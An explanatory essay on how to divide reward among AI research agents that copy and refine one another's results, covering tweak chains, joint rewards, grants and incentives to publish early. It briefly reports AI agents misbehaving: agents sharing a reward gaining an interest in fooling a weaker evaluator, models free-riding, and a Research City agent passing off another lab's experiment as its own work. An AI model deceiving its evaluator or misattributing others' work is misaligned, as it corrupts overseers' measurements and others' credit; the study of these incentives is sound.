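# Dividing credit among AI agents that build on each other's research results

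## What is being divided, and two cases to test every rule on

A multi-agent research system is a group of AI agents that work on the same research problem and can read, copy and improve one another's results. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter or a literature search. Whoever runs the system must decide how to divide the reward between the agent that found a result and the agents that refined it. A credit rule is the procedure that computes each agent's reward from the history of who posted what.

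In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year extending earlier work towards the same goal. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, and OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. People will have to settle that dispute, but the same kind of dependence arises many times a day inside a multi-agent system, where a rule has to divide the credit.

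### The research record and what it is worth

In most of these systems, each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that holds its code and files. It posts results to a common store and reads what others have posted there. This store is the research record, and it may be a forum, a preprint server, a code repository or a leaderboard. An evaluator, usually a program, scores what the agents submit. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, stresses that the evaluator is a proxy: agents maximise a computable score in place of true quality, which nobody can calculate. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have this layout, with nine agents, a sandbox for each, a common forum and a remote scoring server.

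*AgentRxiv* is a good example because Schmidgall and Moor (2025) measured how much sharing papers helped. They set up a preprint server for "laboratories", each a team of language-model agents with roles such as postdoc, professor and machine-learning engineer. A laboratory reads earlier work, plans and runs experiments, writes a report and uploads it, and every other laboratory can immediately find it by searching for similar meaning. The laboratories had to raise the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, only by improving the prompts. Before each new paper, the laboratory reviewed five earlier papers from the server and five from the scientific literature.

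GPT-4o mini started at 70.2% accuracy, and the laboratory's best method reached 78.2% over 40 papers. When Schmidgall and Moor cut off access to the earlier AgentRxiv papers, accuracy stalled at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. Three more runs with access averaged 77.4%, so the advantage was not due to a single lucky run. However, each of these figures is the best of many methods tried on the same 500 questions and is probably somewhat too high. Three laboratories working in parallel reached 79.8%. They got to 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory, but cost about $280 to run instead of $92.

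Much of the gain came from reworking what was already on the server. One paper introduced "Meta-Mirror Prompting" and a later one "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2". Schmidgall and Moor looked through the papers by hand and judged that the better discoveries were mainly variations on existing methods. Longer chains occur too. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked for nearly twelve days on building a language model out of the weights of other models. They posted 1,703 contributions, and the best method descends from 145 of them, made by 15 accounts.

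In one experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked on the same training task without a shared record, so none could see the others' results. Five of them independently found the same first improvement, and they spent about a third of the budget on duplicate work.

So a credit rule that only prevented copying would defeat most of the record's purpose. But none of these experiments shows how agents behave when each earns its own reward. The three parallel laboratories in AgentRxiv had identical configurations and a common objective, and the result did not depend on which laboratory reached it first.

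### Original contributions, refinements, tweaks and copies

An original contribution opens a line of work and does not derive from an earlier entry on the record. A refinement changes or extends an earlier entry. A tweak is a refinement that took almost no work and adds almost nothing to what it copies. An exact copy is an earlier entry posted again unchanged, under another name. (Rerunning someone's experiment to check it is a different activity, and a useful one. Agents in Agora posted 165 such verifications, and none of them claimed the result as new.)

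A result's increment is how much it raises the best score so far. An exact copy has an increment of zero if the evaluator always gives the same entry the same score.

The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is a tweak or a real refinement. In AutoScientists, five of the six isolated agents found the dominant early gain by halving one number, the batch size, which sets how much text the model processes before each update of its weights. An agent may have to run many experiments to learn which number to change. An agent can also rewrite every line of a program without improving it. A tweak is a change that takes little work and brings little gain, and an operator can usually observe only the gain.

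### Reward as payment and reward as training signal

"Reward" has two meanings here, and a credit rule may serve either of them.

The first is payment to someone who can keep it, meaning an agent with a lasting account or memory, or the person or company that owns the agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, discuss credits backed by computing power as a currency, and propose passing small royalties back along the recorded chain of results whenever a later one earns money. Reputation can also serve as payment. *Clarus* (2026) presents a system for coordinating research agents, in which records of past contributions are intended to help other projects find and trust good agents. Payment works through anticipation, so an owner who expects original work to lose money will not run an agent that does it. For the same reason, payment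 can only influence something that lasts. In AIRA₂, a system that Akhbari describes, each worker submits a single candidate solution and then ends with no memory of the attempt, so paying it would be pointless.

The second meaning of credit is a training signal, a number that a training procedure uses to make the preceding behaviour more likely, without anybody receiving anything. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a judge divides the credit for a long research run among its individual turns, with more going to the early and middle turns and to those that delegate work to a coding tool. *CANTANTE* (2026) divides credit among agents instead. A language model compares several executions of the same task and scores each agent from −1 to +1, and those scores are used to optimise the team.

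Copying causes trouble under both meanings of reward. If reward is payment, a copier collects money that the original author needed to cover its costs. After seeing this once, the author's owner stops funding original work or keeps the results private. If reward is a training signal, training pushes the model towards copying, even if no agent foresees or resents being copied. This happens because original work often fails and takes many steps, while copying the leader with a small change succeeds more often and in fewer steps. The agents in a team are often instances of one model, so what one instance learns from a successful tweak can reach all of them, including the ones that used to produce the results worth copying.

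The two cases below state costs and rewards in the same unit. When the reward is a payment, the cost is what the owner spends. When the reward is used for training, the cost stands for the compute and effort that one attempt used and other attempts could have used, and a reward "covers" the cost if it is large enough for training to preserve the behaviour.

### Case 1, the tweak chain, and Case 2, the lemma

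One point of score is worth one unit of reward in both cases.

| Case | Agent | What the agent does | Best score afterwards | Increment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Finds a working method | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | B | Copies A's entry and changes one constant | 61 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 1 | C | Adds a new idea to the leading entry | 81 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | A | Proves a lemma | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | C | Uses the lemma to solve the problem in part | 40 | 40 | 12 |

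In Case 1, A makes an original contribution, B a tweak and C a real refinement. Neither B's change nor C's is worth anything without A's method. C starts from B's version only because it is in the lead. C's idea would have worked just as well on A's version, where it would have reached 80. This matters for any rule that rewards ancestors, because the record places B between A and C even though B's tweak adds only one point to C's result.

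The three agents together produce 81 units of value at a cost of 62, which leaves 19.

Case 2 concerns work that the evaluator cannot measure. A posts a lemma, an auxiliary result that helps to prove something else. The lemma raises no score when A posts it, but C could not have reached 40 without it. The two agents produce 40 units at a cost of 27, leaving a surplus of 13. In both cases, then, there is enough value for everyone who did real work to make a profit, so if one of them makes a loss, the rule is the cause.

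### When the latest best takes all

The simplest credit rule gives the whole reward to whoever holds the best score. Any leaderboard with a single prize uses this rule, and there is a long record of its effects.

From 1998 to 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long programming contests in which every entry's code became public as soon as it was scored. *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2016), an essay that first appeared in 2004, describes how a contestant could open the leading entry, replace a line that listed the numbers from one to ten with a faster expression, and take first place by resubmitting the program under a new name. Contestants complained about such tweaking more than about anything else, and argued on the discussion boards over who was a big contributor and who was "just a tweaker". In 2026 the contest returned with AI agents as players, among them an "Innovator"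 and a "Tweaker". MathWorks' post *Agent vs. Agent* quotes the automated commentary: "Tweaker snatches the lead from Innovator with a surgical strike!" The post is informal and gives no figures on how often this happened.

Under the rule, in Case 1, A posts its method and stands to receive 60, a profit of 10. B changes one constant and posts 61 a moment later. Now B stands to receive 61, and A is down 50. If nobody else posts, that is the final result. If C does post, C receives 81 after spending 12 and B receives nothing, but A is still down 50. In Case 2, C receives 40, a profit of 28, and A loses the 15 it spent on the lemma.

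An agent or owner that expects this has two sensible responses. It can decline to do original work, in which case the final score in both cases is zero. Or it can turn to withholding, which means keeping a finished result private to profit from it later, for instance by posting it just before the contest closes. C then has nothing to build on.

And yet the MathWorks contests were a success. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of them and found that the best solution scored on average 40 times better than the first. One likely reason is that hardly anything was at stake. Prizes were nominal, such as a T-shirt, and people played for reputation and fun. Gulley thought that money would have spoiled it: "An enterprise held together by reputation is easily damaged by cash." Contestants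 who lost first place had still enjoyed the week, whereas a company that loses credit after paying for 50 units of compute has nothing to make up for the expense, so the contests are weak evidence that the rule would work with real costs.

They are better evidence on how much small changes are worth. Among the entries that took the lead, Miu and colleagues counted 16 tweaks for every "leap", their word for a solution with little resemblance to earlier ones. The average successful leap gained about ten times as much as the average successful tweak (0.0033 against 0.0003 on a scale common to all contests). At these averages, 16 tweaks gained 0.0048 in total, more than the one leap. The gains varied very widely, and the study sorted entries by how much code they shared with the leader, so its "tweaks" include substantial refinements like C's as well as trivial ones like B's. Even so, a rule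 that credited only leaps would have left a large part of the progress uncredited. A follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that the main drivers of progress were contestants who both copied and innovated, ahead of pure innovators and habitual copiers.

### What a good rule has to achieve

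The first aim is to cover the costs of everyone who did real work. In Case 1 that means at least 50 for A and 12 for C, and in Case 2 at least 15 for A and 12 for C. The second aim is that copying alone should not be profitable. C also copies, and should be free to, but B's reward should be too small to be worth pursuing.

The rule should also lead agents to publish early. A has to do better by posting its 60 points today than by withholding them, because C cannot start until A posts.

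Finally, the operator needs a bounded budget. In Case 1, paying each agent the score it reached would keep everyone happy but cost 60 + 61 + 81 = 202 units for a result worth 81, with 61 of those units going to B. If total payments may not exceed the value of the result, the operator has 19 units of slack in Case 1 and 13 in Case 2.

Those margins would be ample if the operator could see who had done what, but the evaluator returns only scores. B and C both take the leading entry, change it and post a higher score, and only B and C know the costs that set them apart. The score is even less helpful in Case 2, because A's lemma leaves it unchanged, as an exact copy would.

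## Deciding whether to credit agents separately at all

An operator who cannot see which agents did the work may choose not to credit them separately. The operator can instead give the whole team a joint reward based on its final result, or hand out resources before the work starts so that no agent's share depends on who gets credit for a result. Separate credit is harder to compute and gives agents something to fight over, so it is worth using only if it works better than both alternatives.

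### One reward for the whole team

Under a joint reward, an agent gains nothing by taking a colleague's credit. Suppose the operator splits the value of the final result equally. When B copies A's method in Case 1 and moves the score from 60 to 61, A's payment rises by a third of a unit instead of vanishing. A has no reason to withhold the method, because A's payment also grows with any value C adds by building on it. In Case 2, each agent receives 20, which leaves A a profit of 5 and C a profit of 8, and the operator doesn't have to work out what the lemma was worth.

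In Case 1 the equal split fails. Each agent receives 27, so A, which spent 50, loses 23. C spent 12 on an idea that adds 20 to the total, but it receives only 6.7 of that 20. B receives 27 for changing a constant. A and C would both be better off doing nothing. This is free-riding, because each agent bears the whole cost of its own effort and shares the benefit with everyone else. Unequal shares don't solve the problem. A needs 62% of the final value to recover its 50, and C needs 60% to recover its 12 from the 20 it adds, so together they need more than 100%.

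Some language models do free-ride when they know the payoffs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent choose between keeping a safe 0.35 and paying a fee to uncover a hazard in a colleague's task. Uncovering the hazard made the team succeed, which earned 1 unit, and the agent received a stated share of it. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that helps gives up 0.45 (the fee plus the safe 0.35), so a self-interested agent should help only if its share is above 45%. Across nine fees, GPT-5.6 Sol switched within 1.3 percentage points of the predicted share on average. It never helped just below the threshold and always helped just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the prediction, but it helped in 46% of the decisions where helping reduced its reward. Fable 5 did so in 98% of them, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. The amount of free-riding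 an operator should expect therefore depends on the model. The partners in this experiment followed a script and each decision was short, so it is weaker evidence about research projects that last for days.

A joint reward also gives the agents a common interest in fooling the evaluator. Park studies this situation in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, using a team of strong agents that share one reward from a weaker model.

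### Why no division of the output gets everyone to work

The difficulty in Case 1 is an instance of a general result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) proved that no rule that divides exactly the team's output among its members can give every member the right incentive to work. Border's (2004) lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, fill in the gaps in the proof.

The theorem applies to a team of at least two agents, each of which can choose any amount of effort. More effort always raises the team's output *x*, but each further unit adds no more output than the last and costs at least as much. Agents care only about their pay minus the cost of their effort. The operator sees only the total output, so agent *i*'s pay is some function *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), and the payments must add up to *x* for every *x*. The "right" efforts are those that maximise the surplus, which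 is output minus everyone's costs. The theorem also assumes that everyone works at those efforts and that the surplus is positive. Under these conditions, the right efforts are never an equilibrium, meaning that at least one agent would gain by changing its own effort.

The proof is short for smooth pay rules. At the right level of effort, a little more work by agent *i* raises output by exactly what it costs *i*. For *i* to choose that level, *i*'s pay must rise by the same amount, so *i* must receive all of each extra unit of output. The same is true of every agent, so a team of *n* agents would have to receive *n* units for each extra unit produced. But payments that always add up to the output *x* can rise by only one unit.

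A rule with sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, does not avoid this problem. Suppose output falls short by a small amount ε. Any agent could have caused the shortfall and the operator cannot tell which one did, so to deter them all, the rule must cut each agent's pay by at least what that agent would have saved by slacking. Near the right effort levels, that saving is about ε per agent. Total pay would therefore have to fall by about *n*ε, but the output available to pay out has fallen by only ε.

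The two cases are easier than the theorem's setting because each agent either does its job or does not. If the score in Case 1 ends at 61, the operator can infer that C did nothing. Crediting A with everything up to 61 and C with everything above it would work, provided the operator knew in advance where A's part ends. Research effort is usually closer to the theorem's setting. An agent can run forty experiments instead of fifty, and nobody can tell from a slightly lower score who cut back.

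The theorem stops applying if the operator may keep some of the output. In Case 1 the operator could promise A 60 and C 18 if the score reaches 80, and nothing otherwise. That costs 78, both agents make a profit, and either would lose its bonus by slacking. Holmstrom saw this as the role of an outside principal, who can run a scheme whose payments don't add up to the output. In *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026), a beneficiary outside the team likewise funds a fixed prize for a completion that anyone can verify.

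Most operators of AI teams are such outsiders, but they seldom know what score the team can reach. If the team stops at 79, A loses 50 and the operator gets an almost complete result for free. The operator might even prefer that the team narrowly miss the target. The scheme also relies on agents being indifferent to risk, and Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it does not work in general for agents that are not.

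### What it costs to pay each agent its full contribution

Since each agent should receive the whole of what it adds, the operator could try crediting each one with its marginal contribution, which is the amount by which the final score would fall without its work. In Case 1, there would be nothing without A, so A receives 81. Without B, C's idea would have brought A's version to 80, so B receives 1. Without C, the score would have stayed at 61, so C receives 20. These credits add up to 102, but the final score is only 81. In Case 2, neither agent could have scored anything alone, so each receives 40. Their credits add up to 80, but the final score is only 40.

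When points depend on two agents' work, the operator pays both agents in full for them. In Case 1, C's 20 points depend on A's method, so the operator pays for them twice. The overpayment grows with the number of agents whose work is indispensable. If ten agents each supplied a necessary step, the operator would owe them a total of ten times the value of the result.

A fixed entry fee can recover the difference without weakening anyone's incentive, since an agent pays the same fee however hard it works. This is close to the idea behind the pay rules in *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), which were meant to get the managers of separate units to report honestly and decide as a team would. In Case 1, charging A a fee of 21 would bring the total down to 81. But the operator must set the fee before anyone knows who will find the method or whether C will improve it. If C finds nothing, A's contribution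 is 61, and A loses 10 after the fee and its costs.

The operator could instead scale down all the payments proportionally. In Case 1, this gives A about 64, B 0.8 and C 16, which covers every cost. But with ten indispensable agents, each would receive only a tenth of what it added, so free-riding would return.

### Copies of one model, and agents with different owners

When the reward is a training signal, the operator has no budget to overrun and can give every agent the full 81 points. Each agent then receives the whole of every extra point, as the theorem requires, which removes the economic reason for free-riding. If the agents are copies of one model that train together, their rewards all adjust the same weights, so splitting the reward only changes which behaviour training reinforces. A joint signal reinforces B's change of a constant as much as A's discovery.

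The remaining problem with a shared reward is noise. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, point out that a shared reward can reinforce a message that harmed the answer if the team succeeded anyway. They prove that subtracting from the reward what the others would have scored without an agent leaves that agent's average update unchanged, as long as the subtracted score does not depend on what the agent did. The subtraction can make the update less noisy.

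In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as runs get longer, because one final number has to cover more decisions. Most of the academic methods in the survey were trained on runs of up to about a hundred decisions, while Moonshot reports runs of thousands for its Kimi system. Zhang's argument is qualitative and doesn't include a rate at which the signal decays.

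Training can produce a lazy agent even when both roles share the same weights. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning, with a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or repeated the planner's text. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a drop of only three questions, when training should have raised it. They traced part of the cause to a training formula that divided by the number of turns and so favoured short conversations. Correcting the formula helped only partly. Adding credit for each step's influence on the next, and a reward for restarting after a bad start, brought accuracy to 78.4%. An operator who sees a lazy agent should therefore check for a fault in the training formula before blaming the joint reward.

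Crediting agents separately does not always improve training. Li and colleagues found gains on many tests but not all, and Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, got better results from a joint reward. *COSAC* (2026) suggests that the benefit may depend on what the reward measures. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn. Per-agent credit raised the final reward from 0.84 to 0.91 when the team had to agree on the correct answer, but brought no clear advantage when the reward depended on each agent's own correctness.

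Agents can also receive a mixture of shared and separate credit. In *Assembling the CREW* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), agents that share one policy write the related-work section of a paper. Each agent is rewarded partly for the improvement in the draft and partly for the improvement in whatever it worked on, such as the shared notes. The second part of the reward shrinks over time. A similar reward could credit A's lemma before C uses it. But CREW measures quality mainly by comparison with a section that humans have already written, and an open research problem has no existing solution to compare against.

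In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot avoided dividing credit among agents by training only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the tasks, and leaving the sub-agents frozen. It did this because it was unclear how to assign credit among them and training them together was unstable.

When the agents have different owners, the reward is again money from a limited budget. An owner whose agent loses 23 under an equal split will withdraw it, and an owner whose agent does nothing can enter ten more to collect ten more shares. A joint reward therefore works poorly for agents from competing companies. If a single company owns all the agents and isn't training them, paying them separately only moves money between its own accounts. Credit is then useful mainly for deciding which agents should get more compute.

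### Paying before the work: Research City

Agents can also be paid in compute, in advance. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a deployment of about ten thousand agents in which compute, counted in dollars, is the only currency. A human "mayor" publishes a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. Principal investigators, which are agents that belong to labs and keep their identity and memory between projects, either send a proposal or decline and argue against doing the work. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. One judges whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether the risk is worth taking. The best proposals receive grants until the budget runs out. Each winner then directs around a hundred agents and delivers a report that gives the provenance of every number.

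Such a system would grant A 50 and C 12 in Case 1, and A 15 and C 12 in Case 2. These grants cover every cost, and both totals fit the budget. The system funds the lemma before anyone knows whether it will be useful. B receives almost nothing, because changing a constant costs almost nothing. The operator takes on the risk and also pays for every method that fails.

A lab loses no compute if its result is negative, because the grant was awarded for the proposal. Labs can also win grants to replicate or refute one another's findings, which led to the most striking result so far. The mayor had asked only for better pretraining of language models, and the labs converged on "growth", building a model from a smaller trained one. One lab measured a small gain but could not settle whether to count the compute used to train the small model. Another lab proposed to rebuild the pipeline and rerun the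 comparison with that compute included, and it reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less compute. Other labs have tested the claim and not all agree, and the mayor has opened another call to settle it.

This is early evidence from about 150 proposals, a few tens of grants and a small number of rounds, and no outsiders have reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the system with a central planner or with unorganised agents using the same compute, so the same agents might have found the same thing without grants.

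Grants also postpone part of the credit problem. A principal investigator's reputation depends on the success of its projects, and it affects the next grant if the judges can see it. The next grant can then depend on whether the 30% saving counts as a success for the lab that first measured growth or for the lab that rebuilt the experiment. Asaria and colleagues would pair a visible reputation with a lottery among proposals near the funding line. They leave open whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success. Grants do not prevent copying either. In one funded project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computing system, treated it as its own earlier work and cited its figures.

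Judging proposals also has problems. One small call drew close to a hundred proposals because an agent can write one with little effort. An application fee, a cap per lab or a quick first screening might help, but these are only suggestions so far. The judge of boldness also scored the proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges did. Either the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh, and which it was may affect how an original contribution like A's is judged.

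### When separate credit is worth the trouble

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One owner, short runs, fixed roles | Joint reward |
| One owner, training on long runs with many agents | Separate training signals, if they prove less noisy than the joint one |
| Several owners, each paying its own costs | Separate credit |
| Original work that often fails, or whose value appears late | Grants before the work |
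| Grants that depend on past success | Grants, with separate credit for the reputation record |

In the rows where agents need separate credit, the operator also has to know what each agent contributed and what it used. If A keeps the lemma private, or C uses it without saying so, no rule can credit A for it.

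## Getting agents to publish early and to name their sources

An agent that has just proved a useful lemma can post it at once or keep it private while working on the next step. Posting gives up the agent's head start, because every other agent can then work on the next step too, but if the agent waits, a rival may prove the same lemma and post it first. The better choice depends on how the operator splits the reward between the lemma and the final result.

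### When withholding pays

*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018), the full version of a 2014 paper, models a project as a set of subtasks, some of which need the solutions to others. Each agent works alone. The time it takes to solve a subtask follows an exponential distribution, so an agent that has worked for an hour is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun. The first agent to publish a solution to a subtask receives that subtask's fixed reward. An agent may publish a solution immediately, or wait and work on subtasks that its rivals cannot start yet.

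Their smallest example has two equally able agents and two subtasks, *p* and *q*. Subtask *q* needs the solution to *p* and takes twice as long on average. Suppose one agent has just solved *p*. If it publishes, it collects the reward *R<sub>p</sub>* and has an even chance of winning *R<sub>q</sub>*. If it withholds, it works on *q* while its rival is still working on *p*. The rival has the shorter task and finishes first two times out of three. It then publishes *p* and collects *R<sub>p</sub>*, and the two agents race for *q* on equal terms. The other third of the time, the withholder solves *q* first and takes both rewards.

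Withholding therefore cuts the agent's chance of getting *R<sub>p</sub>* from 1 to 1/3 and raises its chance of getting *R<sub>q</sub>* from 1/2 to 2/3, so on average the agent loses two thirds of *R<sub>p</sub>* and gains one sixth of *R<sub>q</sub>*. Publishing is better if 4*R<sub>p</sub>* is more than *R<sub>q</sub>*, and withholding is better if it is less. In either case, the better choice is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other agent does. If the operator has 40 units to divide between *p* and *q*, it must assign more than 8 to *p* to make publishing the better choice.

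An operator that rewards only the final result sets *R<sub>p</sub>* to zero, and both agents withhold. On a larger project, withholding causes long delays. Suppose a project consists of a sequence of *m* equally hard subtasks, with *n* equally able agents working on it, and one unit of time is the average time an agent needs for one subtask. If everyone publishes, the project takes *m*/*n* units on average. If nobody does, each agent has to complete the whole sequence alone, and the project ends when the first one finishes. That takes time of order *m*, provided the sequence is not very short compared with the number of agents. With 50 subtasks and 100 agents, the project takes about 34 units instead of half a unit.

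### Paying in proportion to difficulty

For a longer line of subtasks, consider agent *i*, which has solved subtask *u* without publishing it and is working on a later subtask *v*. Write *a<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) for the rate at which *i* solves *v*, and *a<sub>−i</sub>*(*v*) for the combined rate of all the others. If the others publish at once, *i* should too, provided that

*a<sub>−i</sub>*(*u*) · *R<sub>u</sub>* ≥ *a<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) · *R<sub>v</sub>* · *a<sub>−i</sub>*(*v*) / (*a<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) + *a<sub>−i</sub>*(*v*))

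for every pair in which *u* comes before *v*. The left side is the rate at which *i* risks losing *R<sub>u</sub>* to a rival. The right side is the rate at which *i* finishes *v*, multiplied by what it gains from having *v* to itself instead of racing for it.

The condition is simpler if a better agent is better at every subtask by the same factor. A subtask's difficulty is the average time it takes. The credit per unit of difficulty for an earlier subtask must then be at least α times that for any later one, where α is the best agent's share of the total ability. With two equal agents, α is 1/2, which gives the factor of four in the example. With ten equal agents, it is only 1/10, because one of the nine rivals will probably solve *u* soon. If one agent has 90% of the ability, α is 0.9.

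When subtasks branch, the discount no longer applies, and an earlier subtask must earn at least as large a reward per unit of difficulty as every subtask that depends on it. Rewards proportional to difficulty satisfy both conditions. This is the most useful result in the paper, since an operator would probably think such rewards fair anyway.

The result guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone publishes, but with more than two agents there may be other equilibria in which not everyone does. Banerjee and colleagues show that proportional rewards rule those out if some agents commit in advance to publishing and their combined ability matches that of any single agent. An operator could arrange this by having some sandboxes post every result automatically.

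Owners with several agents are a harder case, because their agents can share results privately. To keep every such group from gaining, α on a line has to rise to one minus the weakest agent's share of the ability. For ten equal agents that means 0.9 instead of 0.1. Exactly proportional rewards still pass, but there is much less room for error in estimating difficulty. Without private groups, the estimates on a line can be off by up to (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is a third for two equal agents and 82% for ten. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

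### Subtasks that nobody listed

In Case 2, A's lemma costs 15 and C's step costs 12. Suppose the operator had listed both in advance and the costs reflect their difficulty. Rewards proportional to difficulty would give 22.2 of the 40 units to the lemma and 17.8 to the final step, so both agents would profit. If the only aim were to prevent withholding, the lemma's reward would need to be 15.4 units with two equal agents competing, and only 4.4 with ten.

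With ten agents, then, a reward large enough to get the lemma published could be far too small to make finding it worthwhile. The model leaves this out because it doesn't count the agents' effort against their reward and assumes they have already committed to the project. An operator also has to consider that if ten agents try to prove the lemma and it rewards only the first, the other nine get nothing for their work.

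The larger difficulty is that the operator in Case 2 did not list the lemma. In the model, someone sets the subtasks, their order and their rewards before work begins. That may suit a project with a detailed plan, but an operator can seldom list original contributions in advance. An unlisted lemma earns no reward, so A withholds it.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest splitting a large project into many small subtasks, and point to Polymath, a series of projects in which mathematicians work on open problems in public. The first Polymath results appeared under a shared pseudonym, and the project's wiki later began to list each person's contributions. A planning agent could do some of the splitting. But an operator cannot promise a reward for every lemma posted, because agents can produce unlimited lemmas that are true but useless.

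The alternative is to pay A after C has used the lemma, out of the 40 units that C's result earns. A then has to believe, before it publishes, that somebody will use the lemma and that the operator will find out. If A expects the operator to notice only half the time, a promised 15.4 units is worth at most 7.7 to A. Whether agents publish unplanned work early therefore depends on how reliably the operator can trace its use.

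### What agents do with results that others publish early

Early publication also affects what everyone else works on. In the branching version of the model, all agents move to whichever open subtask offers the largest reward per unit of difficulty, unless rewards are exactly proportional to difficulty. This herding doesn't slow the work if the agents differ only in overall ability, but it does if they are specialists. In one of the paper's examples, ten agents are each good at a different one of ten subtasks. Working as a herd takes them 5 units of time on average, while working on their own specialities takes at most 2.9.

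Boudreau and Lakhani found the same mix of benefit and drawback in experiments with people, which they ran in contests on TopCoder, a competitive programming platform. According to a summary by Banerjee and colleagues, rewarding intermediate results made problem solving more efficient but also led to herding.

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with agents, by a team that includes one of AgentRxiv's two creators. According to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, and wrote 936 studies. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so agents evidently published their failures. A leaderboard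 gives no credit for a negative result, even though publishing one can save other agents from repeating the work.

Giving null results equal credit requires some checking, however. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. An operator that rewards such claims may steer later agents away from ideas that work.

The society's agents produced citation chains no deeper than a random baseline would predict, while the best method in Agora had 145 commits in its ancestry. This is possibly because Agora's agents all pursued a single score and had instructions to start from an earlier commit, whereas the society's agents worked on many topics. If so, a shared record is not enough to produce cumulative work, and the task matters a good deal.

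In controlled trials within the same study, agents that could see one another's scores explored less and gathered around whichever approach took an early lead. This is worse than herding in the model because an early leader in research may be a dead end, whereas the model's project needs every subtask, including the one the herd has chosen.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. In continual learning, the agents' largest topic, 20% of their studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90% of human conference papers. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage in the ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured replication process. Maier does not compare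 how original the agents' work was under different credit rules, so the shortage of new ideas may be unrelated to how the agents earned credit.

An operator can try to counter crowding by changing what agents see. Partway through the Agora run, Zhang and colleagues found that more than a third of all activity belonged to one cluster of similar ideas. They added a display of neglected directions and told eight of the workers to consult it first. Less than two hours after those workers restarted, one of them published an improvement from a kind of edit that nobody had got to work before. The researchers introduced the display and the instructions at the same time, so the run doesn't show which of them helped.

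### Five kinds of evidence about sources

To pay A for a lemma that C used, the operator needs evidence that C used it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared citations | What an agent says it built on | Anything the agent leaves out |
| Logs of reading | What an agent opened, and when | Whether it used what it read, and anything it learned elsewhere |
| Code history | Which earlier code a result contains or runs | Ideas that an agent rewrote from scratch |
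| Similarity tests | That two results are alike | Whether one came from the other |
| Hashed timestamps | That a file existed by a certain date | Where its contents came from |

Agora combines declared citations with code history. Every contribution is a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of code. A session chooses an earlier commit, makes one change and publishes the result with a link to that commit. The server timestamps the result, and the Git history keeps every accepted commit unaltered. Each contribution receives an evidence score. The score rises by 5 points for most contributions that other accounts build directly on the original, by 20 for a successful reproduction and by 10 for a partial one. A failed reproduction lowers it by 20. Links from the author's own account don't count.

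Even so, the parent links left out the most valuable steps. The four earliest milestones reduced the error from 3.39 to 1.93, about 98% of the total improvement. Their descriptions show that they led to the best method, but they are not among its recorded ancestors. A rule that passed royalties along the recorded links would have given them nothing.

Some influence between workers never appeared in the record. Eight of the workers ran on one machine and could see the names of one another's running programs. Several of them, including the one that wrote the winning module, reported choosing an experiment after looking at what the others were running.

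Code history alone would miss more. The winning program uses 83 modules, but its authors linked it to 145 commits. Code history would also miss A's lemma if C copied the proof into its own file under another name.

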